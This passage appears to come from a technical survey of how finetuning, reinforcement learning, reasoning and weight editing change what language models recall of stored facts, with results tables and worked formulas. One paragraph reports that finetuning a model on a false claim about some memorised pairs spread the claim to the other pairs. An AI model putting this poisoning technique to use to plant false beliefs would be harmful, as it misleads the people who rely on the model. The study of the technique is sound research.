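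Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, tested how much the gain depends on the mix of answers. They finetuned T5, a model with 11 billion weights, on 30,000 facts and tested it on others. In one version, the training and test answers had similar frequencies. In another, all of a relation's training answers were equally frequent. In the third, no test answer occurred in the training set. The table gives hits@1 as a percentage.

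| Training answers compared with test answers | Before finetuning | With a few examples in the prompt | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar frequencies | 35.2 | 47.0 | 51.9 |
| Uniform in training, natural in the test | 35.2 | 42.8 | 43.6 |
| No answers in common | 19.5 | 27.0 | 18.0 |

The first two rows use the same test facts, so changing the training answers alone removed half of the gain. In the last row, finetuning made answers slightly worse. Putting a few examples in the prompt, which changes no weights, produced most of the improvement in the first two rows and was the only thing that helped in the last.

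Kazemi and colleagues also looked at individual answers about birthplaces. In the version with similar frequencies, finetuning replaced a wrong place with the right one for 115 people. For 90 of them, the original model had named the correct country where the test expected a city, so finetuning taught it how specific to be. This kind of learning does carry over to independent facts, but it corrects the model's interpretation of the question more than its factual errors.

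Finetuning also made some correct answers wrong. The original model correctly answered that Marat Makhmutov was born in Moscow, but after finetuning on data in which Moscow and Baku were each the answer five times, it answered Baku. Kazemi and colleagues call this *frequency shock*. Baku had appeared less often than Moscow in the pretraining data, so five more appearances increased the model's tendency to answer Baku more than its tendency to answer Moscow. After finetuning on data in which each answer appeared equally often, the model gave one of ten rare places as its answer about six times as often as before, and the share of those answers that were correct fell from 47.9% to 14.4%. When the training and test answers did not overlap, 60 correct birthplaces became wrong, and 59 of the new answers came from the training set.

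This matters for debiased finetuning because its filter probably removes common answers more often than rare ones. The training answers would then be more evenly distributed than the test answers, and the harm from this mismatch might hide a real benefit. But Kang and Choi saw no difference between the debiased model and the control at any level of co-occurrence. For this to be the whole explanation, the harm and the benefit would have had to cancel at every level, which seems unlikely.

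### What a model loses without well-known facts

Removing frequent word pairs could do harm, because the facts with the most familiar answers may be good training material. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that finetuning on lesser-known facts lowered accuracy on other facts by 5 to 10% compared with finetuning on well-known ones. Every training fact was true, so false data can't explain the loss.

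They explain it with a transformer reduced to a single attention layer. To answer a question such as "What sport does this person play?", it adds up two influences on each possible answer $a$:

$$\text{score}(a)=\alpha\,v_s(a)+(1-\alpha)\,v_r(a)$$

Here $v_s(a)$ is how strongly the subject's name points to answer $a$, $v_r(a)$ is how strongly the wording of the question points to it, and $\alpha$ is the share of attention that goes to the name. Ghosal and colleagues call the value of $v_s$ for the correct answer the fact's *salience*. They prove that, under certain conditions, salience grows with the number of times the fact appears in pretraining.

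Suppose a little-known cricketer's name points to cricket with a strength of 2, and the question's wording points to football with a strength of 1. If the model splits its attention equally between the name and the wording, cricket scores 1 and football 0.5, so it correctly answers cricket. If only a quarter of the attention goes to the name, cricket scores 0.5 and football 0.75, so the model answers football, although the value for cricket is still in its weights. For a famous cricketer whose name has a strength of 6, cricket would score 1.5 and still win. A shift of attention away from names therefore hurts weakly stored facts first.

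Finetuning can shift the model's attention from the subject's name to the wording of the question. Each training step increases attention to whichever of the two better predicts the correct answer. This is the name if the model has stored the fact well, but it tends to be the wording if the fact is poorly stored, because the name then doesn't favor any particular answer. The wording is the same for every subject, so increasing attention to it for one question increases it for all questions about that relation. Training on many obscure athletes can therefore teach the model to ignore athletes' names.

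The theorems cover only the simplified network, but Ghosal and colleagues also tested Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They trained it only on questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set had the more popular half of the subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other had the more obscure half. All the test questions had other answers, so repeating a training answer was always wrong. The untuned model got 20.1% right, the model trained on obscure subjects 37.4%, and the model trained on popular ones 44.5%.

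Much of the rise from 20.1% may reflect the answer format. The seven-point difference between the two finetuned models is harder to dismiss, because both were trained on the same questions with the same answers in the same proportions. The difference was small for the most popular fifth of the test subjects and grew as less popular subjects were included, which rules out the explanation that models do best on subjects like those in their training set. The model trained on popular subjects also gave more attention to the subject's name, as the theory predicts.

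Results on ordinary question sets were similar. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 2 scored 61.4% after training on the half of the data most familiar to it, 55.6% after training on the other half, and 58.8% after training on everything. On two other question sets, Ghosal and colleagues also tried training on a random half, which worked nearly as well as the popular half and clearly better than the obscure half. A moderate number of well-known facts seems enough to offset most of the damage from obscure ones.

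Co-occurrence bias is nearly the opposite of this kind of neglect. A model that answers Toronto for Canada's capital relies on the subject and attends too little to the relation, while a model that answers football for a cricketer does the reverse. Debiased finetuning discards the facts whose subjects point most strongly to their objects, which in Ghosal and colleagues' theory are the facts that keep attention on the subject. Discarding them to reduce co-occurrence bias could therefore make the model neglect the subject more.

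If the theory applied directly, Kang and Choi's debiased model should have scored below its random control on test facts, just as the obscure half did worse than the random half. It scored about the same, most likely because the two studies rank facts differently. If only two documents mention a footballer, and both are about football, the conditional probability of "football" is 1, so debiased finetuning discards the fact even though it is obscure. Canada and Ottawa could have a score of only 0.019 and stay in the training set, because so many documents mention Canada for other reasons. Kang and Choi's filter thus removes some obscure facts and keeps some famous ones. Their result neither confirms nor refutes the theory, but the theory gives a reason to doubt that a stricter filter would work better.

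Well-known facts are not always the best choice either. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how reliably Google's PaLM 2 answered them before finetuning. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. A fact was highly known if the model's top answer was right every time, and maybe known if it was right only some of the time. It was weakly known if the right answer came up only when they sampled with randomness, and unknown if it never came up. They then finetuned the model on each category separately and measured its accuracy (in %) on separate test facts.

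| Training facts | All test facts | Highly known test facts | Maybe known test facts | All test facts, after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 40.0 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 43.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 41.8 |

Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time worked best, mainly because it helped with other facts of the same sort. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for memorising the identifiers of biomedical terms, where finetuning helped most with moderately common terms and did little for very rare or very common ones.

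Discarding the best-known facts may therefore do no harm if enough half-known ones remain. A filter based on co-occurrence doesn't check for this, and it may keep many facts that the model doesn't know at all. Training on unknown facts alone produced the worst results in the table, though the damage came mostly with long training. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts were roughly neutral if they stopped training when accuracy on a development set peaked, because the model had learned few of them by then. Kang and Choi trained for only three passes through the data, but by then all their models except the smallest could reproduce most of the training facts, so any harm from learning unknown facts had probably already occurred.

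### Forgetting known facts outside the training set

Finetuning a model to correct its errors means training it largely on facts it gets wrong. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured how this affects answers that were already right. They trained a model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts from the same relations. These facts don't follow from one another, so they didn't expect the training to improve the model's answers and looked only for harm.

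The main results are for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. In the first one or two passes through the data, it learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts climbed to 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%. A model trained on the known facts alone ended at 95.8%. The larger models that Kaplan and colleagues tested, with 7 and 8 billion weights, followed the same pattern. These are effects on independent facts, so corrections did transfer here, but in the wrong direction. (Reinforcement learning on hard facts should largely avoid this particular danger, since it strengthens only answers that the model already produces.)

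The remedy that Kaplan and colleagues propose is *self-distillation*. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and store a frozen copy. Training then continues on all the facts with a second term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the frozen copy's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With this penalty, held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model still learned nearly as many of the new facts as before. Kazemi and colleagues had used a related idea to counter frequency shock. They averaged the finetuned model's scores with those of the original model given a few examples, which raised hits@1 from 43.6%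 to 46.9% with uniform training answers.

Updating only the attention layers kept held-out accuracy at 93.1%, but the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts. This method therefore suits teaching a format but is useless for correcting errors. Both this method and self-distillation also worked on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard finetuning, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training.

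To find out why the model forgets, Kaplan and colleagues taught it which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after a million facts about places with name-like names, but by at most 4 points after a million facts about places with codes. Names with some pieces replaced by code caused intermediate amounts of forgetting. If the cause were a shortage of storage space, name-like names and codes would have led to similar losses.

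Their explanation treats the model's memory as a matrix that turns a subject's internal vector, $k$, into an answer. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of Greece for Milan by an amount proportional to

$$\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

This is the overlap between the two places' vectors, which is large for two city-like names and small for a city and a code, so learning about Bergadena also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. The account is idealised, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only that it predicts the order of the effects, not their size. It is bad news for someone correcting real errors, because the names of real cities are much like one another.

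Self-distillation preserves answers the model already got right, but it gives no reason to expect that training on Canada's capital will change the model's answer for Australia's capital from Sydney to Canberra.

### Debiasing for new wordings

Other methods also go by the name of debiasing but aim at different targets. In *UniArk*, Yang and colleagues wanted models to extract facts reliably when the prompt uses words that the training did not. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained small added layers, called adapters, on one sentence template per relation. Their method adds two things to ordinary adapter training:

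- When the subject or the object is hidden, an extra term in the loss pushes the model to spread its probability evenly over the likely answers, so that the template alone favours none of them.
- The model also sees each prompt with "It is true that" and "It is false that" in front. Its final prediction combines the versions, and the "false" version counts against an answer.

In the main test, they used facts and wordings that were both left out of training. The training and test facts came from separate splits. The new wordings came from ParaRel, an older collection, and ParaTrex, a set of 1,526 paraphrases that GPT-3.5 wrote and they checked by hand. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, for BERT-large on a scale from 0 to 100.

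| Method | Template used in training | New wordings, ParaTrex | New wordings, ParaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 20.68 | 14.21 | 16.00 |
| Adapters | 32.10 | 24.69 | 27.34 |
| UniArk | 32.14 | 27.99 | 28.48 |
| Full finetuning | 30.85 | 28.50 | 29.27 |

UniArk did better than plain adapters on new wordings, but slightly worse than finetuning the whole model. Full finetuning also did best on new wordings with RoBERTa, the other model tested. Most of UniArk's gain came from the true-and-false prompts. Its ParaTrex score fell to 25.3 without them, but only to 26.9 without the loss term.

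The first column is more relevant to independent facts. UniArk cut correct guesses with the subject hidden from 12.77% under plain adapters to 0.04%, but accuracy on test facts in the training template barely changed, from 32.10 to 32.14. Removing the model's preference for certain answers did not help it answer noticeably more facts correctly. Accuracy also did not fall, which suggests that the adapters' test score had not depended much on those guesses.

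### Debiasing against popular wrong options

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, leave the weights alone and correct the model's choice as it answers a multiple-choice question. They measure an option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Their method, PopDebias, multiplies the model's probability for each option $i$ by a weight that falls with popularity:

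$$w_i=1-b\,\frac{\text{Pop}_i}{\max_j \text{Pop}_j}$$

The number $b$ sets the strength of the correction for each question. A small statistical model estimates it from features such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its first choice. Suppose a model gives Toronto a probability of 0.5 and Ottawa 0.3, and their popularity scores are 1 and 0.4. If $b$ is 0.6, Toronto's probability shrinks to 0.2 and Ottawa's to 0.228, so Ottawa wins. (The method then rescales the probabilities and makes them less confident, but their order stays the same.)

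Abdallah and colleagues fitted the estimator on 10% of the questions, with known answers, and held out the rest. In this sense, the correction carries over to questions outside the calibration set. When every wrong option was more popular than the right one, the correction raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 points across eight models, and by up to 54.1 points.

These numbers are weak evidence about recall. In that setting the right option is always the least popular of the four, so a rule that picked the least popular option would score 100% without any knowledge of the facts, and almost any penalty on popularity has to raise the score. This setup also explains most of the strong correlation that Abdallah and colleagues report between popular choices and errors, since every wrong option was more popular than the right one. When the right option was the most popular, PopDebias gained only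 about 2 points.

The evidence for the bias itself is stronger. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 65.1% with randomly chosen wrong options to 58.7% with very popular ones, and o1-mini, a model that reasons before answering, dropped from 70.1% to 64.5%. The questions and right answers were the same in both settings. Some smaller models showed no such drop. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights rose from 44.9% to 45.5%, perhaps because some famous wrong answers are easy to rule out.

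PopDebias could still be useful where popular wrong options are common. But it needs a list of options with a popularity score for each, so it cannot help with an open question such as "What is the capital of Australia?"

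## Can training make other stored facts easier to recall?

Reinforcement learning has produced much larger gains on independent facts than debiased finetuning did. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues trained models on one set of questions and tested them on others, after removing test questions that asked for a fact from the training set. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy rose by 5 to 16 points on three of the four question collections.

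### Training on right and wrong answers

The main experiments used Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, and up to 10,000 training questions from each collection. For every question, the model gave five short answers, and a judge model marked each one 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then compared the marks within the group of five. An answer with the mark $r_i$ gets the score

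$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. Suppose the model answers Ottawa once and Toronto four times. The mean mark is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so Ottawa scores 2 and each Toronto scores −0.5. Training then makes the model a little more likely to answer Ottawa next time. When four of its five answers are right, each Ottawa scores 0.5, and the changes become smaller. If all five answers get the same mark, every score is zero.

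Yang and colleagues compared GRPO with three other ways of training on the same questions. Supervised finetuning trains the model on the correct answers. Rejection finetuning trains it only on the correct answers it generated itself. Preference optimisation uses fixed pairs, each containing the correct answer and the wrong answer that the original model gave most often. The table gives Llama 3.1's accuracy on the test questions, in %.

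| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54 | 30.15 | 23.52 | 5.43 |
| Supervised finetuning | 62.35 | 29.45 | 29.52 | 5.43 |
| Rejection finetuning | 65.21 | 36.70 | 27.75 | 5.52 |
| Preference optimisation | 64.40 | 30.48 | 24.49 | 5.11 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.89 | 46.39 | 31.44 | 4.74 |

On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 16 points, while supervised finetuning slightly lowered it. Rejection finetuning uses fresh samples from the model as it changes but doesn't penalise wrong answers. Preference optimisation penalises only the wrong answers in pairs that the researchers prepared in advance. These results fit Yang and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning does better because it combines fresh samples with negative feedback.

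They also write that supervised finetuning fails to generalise to new questions, but PopQA is an exception. With Llama, supervised finetuning raised the PopQA score by 6 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 8. With Qwen, supervised finetuning raised the score from 16.96% to 22.07%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 22.27%. PopQA's questions follow a small number of fixed templates, so a model can learn much about the expected kind of answer from other questions with the same template.

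No method improved accuracy on SimpleQA. The models answered only about 4 or 5% of its questions correctly before training, so in most groups all five answers were presumably wrong, which left no differences in reward for GRPO to use.

The result on Natural Questions held up in larger models. Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion weights rose from 34.64% to 49.61%. Taking a vote among 32 answers from the model before this training barely helped, because if the model usually gives a wrong answer, such as Toronto, that answer also wins the vote.

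### Answers that the model already gave occasionally

To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues took the test questions that a model had answered wrongly and sorted them by accessibility, the share of right answers in 128 attempts before training. They then measured the repair rate, the share of these questions that the trained model answered correctly. The repair rate was about 52% for questions where the right answer had come up 9 to 16 times, and about 84% where it had come up at least 65 times. Even when the right answer had never come up, the trained model answered 6 to 13% of the questions correctly.

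The high repair rate for accessible answers is not very impressive. If more than half of a model's sampled answers are right but its most probable answer is wrong, the right and wrong answers must have similar probabilities, and a small change can reverse their order. Repair rates also leave out answers that were right before training and wrong after it. The repairs at zero accessibility are more interesting, but an answer with a probability of 0.5% has about an even chance of never appearing in 128 attempts, so the model may already have been able to give some of these answers occasionally.

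The pass@k curves, which show how often at least one of *k* answers is right, support the same interpretation. With one or two attempts, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts each, most of the difference between them disappeared. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce, and added few new ones. The curves can't show that these answers were stored facts, because a model can also get many questions right by guessing 256 times.

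### Why hard questions taught the most

To find out which training questions mattered, Yang and colleagues next sorted them by accessibility, trained separate models on equal-sized subsets, and measured how much of the full gain each subset produced.

| Right answers in 128 attempts before training | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

Training on only the questions that the model had never got right recovered more of the gain than training on any other single group, though these questions were only about 18% of the training data. Adding the middle group recovered the full gain on average. The shares in the table add up to far more than 100%, which suggests that different questions taught the models largely the same thing, as one would expect if the training changed something general.

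GRPO can use a question even if the model's earlier answers to it were all wrong, because the model got 40 more attempts during training, with five answers in each of eight passes. A right answer with a probability of 0.5% has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 40 attempts, even if training on other questions doesn't make it more likely. When it appears, it is usually the only right answer in its group and gets the highest possible score. The average mark on these questions started near zero and rose steadily.

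This seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that finetuning on lesser-known facts made models worse at recalling others. The results probably differ because supervised finetuning pushes a model towards the given answer even if its weights don't hold the fact, which can train it to ignore subjects' names. With GRPO, a question doesn't change the weights while all the model's answers to it are wrong. A hard fact therefore affects the weights only after the model has produced it, which is more likely if the weights hold some trace of it. In effect, GRPO selects the hard facts that are weakly stored, which resemble the half-known facts that worked best in the supervised finetuning experiments by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues.

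The explanation would be easy to test by finetuning a model in the ordinary way on the same hard questions. The two studies also define difficulty differently. Ghosal and colleagues ranked facts mostly by the popularity of their subjects, while Yang and colleagues ranked them by the model's own success. Some of the right answers that GRPO rewards must be lucky guesses, so a model can learn new answers to the training questions this way, but these can't directly supply the answers to independent test questions.

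### How much of the gain is recall?

Training and test questions could share an answer, so part of the gain might come from learned answer patterns, as it did when Zhong and colleagues tuned prompts for BERT.

Supervised finetuning is a useful control because it used the same questions together with their answers, so it had at least as good a chance to teach the models which answers are common and what form they should take. On Natural Questions it never gained more than 2.6 points, compared with 13 to 16 for reinforcement learning, so common answers are unlikely to explain most of reinforcement learning's gain. However, supervised finetuning may also have damaged stored facts, which would have hidden some of its benefit. On PopQA, its gains were 73 to 96% as large as those from reinforcement learning, so answer patterns could explain most of the improvement.

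Another experiment replaced the judge with a program that accepted only an exact match with the reference answer. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by only 1 to 4 points, although this stricter reward should have worked well if the models had mainly been learning to answer in a standard short form. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the program rejecting many right answers, which left the models with too few rewards.

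Other evidence suggests that better recall explains only part of the gain. After training, the Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 34.12% on Natural Questions, almost the same as the untrained model with 72 billion. The small model may have stored nearly as many of the facts as the large one could readily produce. But both models may also have lost points for not following the question collection's conventions, such as how specific an answer should be, and training may have taught the small one those conventions. The gain was also smaller when people marked a sample of answers than the judge's marks suggested.

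The gain doesn't appear in every set-up either. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the method from *Beyond Reasoning* as a baseline and trained the same Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Accuracy went from 28.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions, from 51.6% to 52.0% on TriviaQA and from 18.0% to 18.3% on PopQA. *Beyond Reasoning* had reported clear gains when the model was trained on one of these three collections and tested on another. Unlike *Beyond Reasoning*, *From Storage to Access* put up to ten retrieved triples before each question, none of which contained the answer. The model could therefore earn rewards by making better use of the triples, without getting better at recall.

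Ying and colleagues first reward a model for writing down missing facts that help a second, frozen model to answer, then train the first model to reason its way to an answer itself. After training on HotpotQA, this model scored 59.5% on TriviaQA and 33.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 51.2% and 28.3% for the original model with reasoning. So training on HotpotQA can improve answers on other question collections, at least when the training rewards the model for stating facts.

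### Recall through written reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to reason before it answers a factual question. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, using training questions only from TriviaQA. It scored answers by exact match and extracted recall. Exact match requires the whole answer to equal a reference answer. For extracted recall, another model picks the answer out of the response, and that answer is correct if it contains a reference answer.

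| Test questions | Exact match, before and after | Extracted recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6 | 60.1 → 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2 | 30.7 → 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 → 17.0 | 25.5 → 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3 | 3.5 → 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, exact match improved by 27 points and extracted recall by 10, so most of the exact-match gain came from learning to give the bare answer. The 4-point gain in extracted recall on Natural Questions is better evidence that training helped with other facts. It is much smaller than the gains in *Beyond Reasoning*, but the model had trained on a different collection and could already reason. Supervised finetuning on the model's own successful reasoning added less than 1 point there.

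The model's written reasoning didn't visibly improve after training. It grew slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and the trained model often just named the right answer earlier. Training seems more likely to have changed which answers the model recalls than to have improved how it searches for them.

Reasoning helps recall even without new training. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, so both versions had the same facts in their weights. The reasoning version solved more questions at every number of attempts up to 100, and its lead often widened with more attempts. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score at some numbers of attempts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, by contrast, the trained model's lead shrank with more attempts. Reasoning therefore seems to produce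 answers that a model hardly ever gives without it, though it might also help the model vary its guesses.

To find out why, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the SimpleQA questions was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, so the extra computation helped even when the text contained no useful information. Very long filler made the results worse again. Recalling related facts also helped. When the researchers switched reasoning off and gave the model a short list of the facts it had recalled, leaving out statements that gave away the answer, it recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. However, the model can invent these facts, and reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

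### Moving a model's answers to a later year

A model may store several answers to a question because the right one has changed over time. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested whether finetuning a model on recent answers to some questions makes it give recent answers to others. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training text ran up to September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019.

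They finetuned the 70-billion-parameter version on 5,000 questions and their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year. They chose questions for which the model already gave the 2022 answer, or something close to it, in some of ten attempts. On the 9,000 test questions, agreement with the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.9 on the F1 scale, which gives partial credit for shared words.

The score against the best-matching answer from any year fell only from 55.9 to 55.4. Training therefore added no knowledge about these subjects, but the model gave a later answer more often. Stating the year and including five examples in the prompt worked almost as well, with an F1 score of 27.4, which also suggests that the 2022 answers were already in the weights.

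Zhao and colleagues were fairly careful to keep the test facts out of the training set. No Wikipedia page supplied questions to both sets, and they removed questions that closely resembled others. They also discarded most questions with numerical or very common answers. The improvement was no greater for test questions that resembled training questions. Some test facts may still be related to training facts, since tables on two different pages can record the same event.

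Two control runs make it unlikely that the model had only learned the format. Finetuning on the same kind of questions with answers from random years did not shift the model towards recent answers, and neither did finetuning on Natural Questions. The model could still have partly learned to prefer names that were prominent in 2022, which would help on unrelated questions from that year.

Finetuning on Natural Questions moved the model's answers towards what was true in 2017, probably because the dataset was collected around then. Reinforcement learning on Natural Questions could have a similar effect. If so, some of the gain in *Beyond Reasoning* might come from matching the date of the reference answers. That would still be a change in what the model retrieves, but it wouldn't help someone asking today.

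### Learning to answer a form of question

A model can also recall a fact when prompted with one wording but not with another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether training on some facts can help a model recall other facts from more wordings. They taught two copies of Pythia-410M, a small model, the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw each fact only as a statement, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw it in five forms, including questions and lines like "Capital of A: B." Both copies then trained in the same way on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The table shows the percentage of the new capitals that each copy produced.

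| Request | First trained on statements only | First trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |

These tests use reworded facts, but the difference between the copies comes entirely from their training on independent facts. The first copy still scored zero on "- Capital of X:" after four times as much training on the new statements.

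The second copy applied what it had learned to new facts much better than to new forms. One new form, "- Capital of X:", differs from one of the five training forms only by a hyphen. Answers improved only a little on the two forms that shared no pair of neighbouring tokens with any training form, and they got worse on one paraphrase.

This kind of transfer didn't require correct facts. When Jang and colleagues paired every country in the first stage with another country's capital, the model still produced 68% of the new capitals, averaged over the two forms that had improved most. When the first stage was about currencies, it produced 94% of them. The model had learned how to respond to a form of request and could apply that to whatever facts it learned later.

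Jang and colleagues traced the effect to what they call the context state, the network's internal vector at the last position before the answer. They gave the statement-only model "- Capital of X:" and replaced this vector with the one it computes for "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement cut accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Vectors from questions about other countries also worked, and vectors from questions about currencies restored 94.6%.

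The researchers also shifted the model's context state towards the state for a different kind of request while it learned the new statements, instead of during the test. The model then answered 94.3% of requests of the form "The capital of X:" without any intervention, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after a random shift. All the models in these experiments were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights. Qwen 2.5 could already answer many "- Capital of X:" requests without help, so larger and better trained models may have less to gain.

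Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, first had a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model memorise invented pairs joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then finetuned it on half of the pairs with a real question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The model had to work out from these examples that [X] meant "mother".

After the model trained once on 50 pairs for each of five relations, its average probability for the right answer to the same question about the other 50 rose from 0.18 to 0.79. With new wordings it rose only from 0 to 0.17, but that often made the right answer the most probable one. When the model wrote up to 50 tokens, the answer appeared in 76% of cases. The model also answered in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, though English worked best. For facts about authors, training on a single example repeated eight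 times reached 75% on new wordings.

The second phase worked much better when the model had memorised the facts more thoroughly in the first. After three passes of memorisation, the model could recall about half of the author facts through the meaningless token, and the second phase brought accuracy on new wordings to 35%. After six passes it could recall all of them, and the same second phase brought accuracy to 89%. When Wu and colleagues left out the token and had the model memorise bare pairs of names, finetuning on some pairs didn't help with the others. The shared token seems to link the facts, so that a new meaning for the token applies to all of them.

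As with the wrong capitals, this process works with false claims. Wu and colleagues took 50 of the mother-and-child pairs the model had memorised and finetuned it on the claim that the mother was abusing the child. The model then extended the claim to the other 50 pairs, while still answering ordinary questions about those pairs correctly.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Two theoretical studies explain how a few examples could make a large store of facts easier to recall. Both study prompts that never name the relation between the items they pair. In one example from *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026), the prompt pairs Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, then mentions the Parthenon. The model has to infer that the prompt is about countries and answer Greece.

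Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on invented facts about 256 subjects, using sentence-like patterns that indicated the relation. The model learned the facts but scored close to zero on prompts without those patterns. After finetuning on prompts without the patterns for half of the subjects, it also succeeded on such prompts for the other half. The researchers conclude that finetuning taught the model a new way to reach the facts it had already learned, and no new facts. Finetuning on more subjects improved the result.

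Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove how few examples this can take in a simpler network. It has one attention layer, followed by a fixed memory that the researchers construct by hand to hold every fact. Suppose the memory contains these facts:

| Person | Born in | Worked in |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Boston | New York |
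| Alice | New York | Boston |
| Bob | Chicago | San Francisco |

The prompt pairs Jack with Boston and Alice with New York, then names Bob. The relation must be birthplace, so the answer is Chicago. But a network that pays equal attention to all four words in the two pairs sees only a mixture of Jack, Alice, Boston and New York, which fits workplaces just as well. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be its attention to Jack and Boston, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ its attention to Alice and New York. The memory's score for birthplace exceeds its score for workplace by an amount proportional to

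$$(v_1-v_3)(v_2-v_4)$$

With equal attention, this is zero. If the network gives attention of 0.4 to each word of the first pair and 0.1 to each word of the second, it is 0.09, and birthplace wins. Huang and colleagues show that finetuning in a small case of this kind first teaches the network to ignore Bob while it works out the relation. A small random change then makes the attention to the two pairs unequal, and further training increases attention to one pair and reduces it to the other.

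The network has attention weights for positions in the prompt, not for particular names such as Jack or Boston, so a pattern it learns from a few people works for everyone in the memory. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of finetuning examples needed for 99% accuracy grows no faster than a fixed power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of subjects. Going from a thousand subjects to a million only doubles $\log n$. In their experiments, eight examples were often enough for the network to identify the relation.

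The proof makes the generous assumptions that finetuning changes only the attention to positions and that two pairs are always enough to identify the relation. The training examples also state the relation as an intermediate step before the answer. Without that step, the network can't get more than a third of the prompts right.

Perhaps the theory's most important condition is that memory is perfect, meaning that the right answer always scores highest once the network has identified the person and the relation. This resembles the invented capitals and the thoroughly memorised pairs, where the model had learned the facts well and lacked only a way to reach them. A model that outputs Toronto when asked plainly for Canada's capital has a different problem, because it can identify the country and the relation but still scores a wrong answer higher. The theory doesn't cover that case, so it can't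 predict how many other capitals would have to be corrected before the model's answer for Australia changed from Sydney to Canberra.

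## How does an edit rewrite a fact, and what else should it change?

When a model says Toronto is Canada's capital because its weights score Toronto above Ottawa, a developer can try to change those weights directly. Meng and colleagues used a method called ROME, which changes a single matrix, to make a model say the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME's formula is short enough to work through by hand, and it also predicts which other answers will change.

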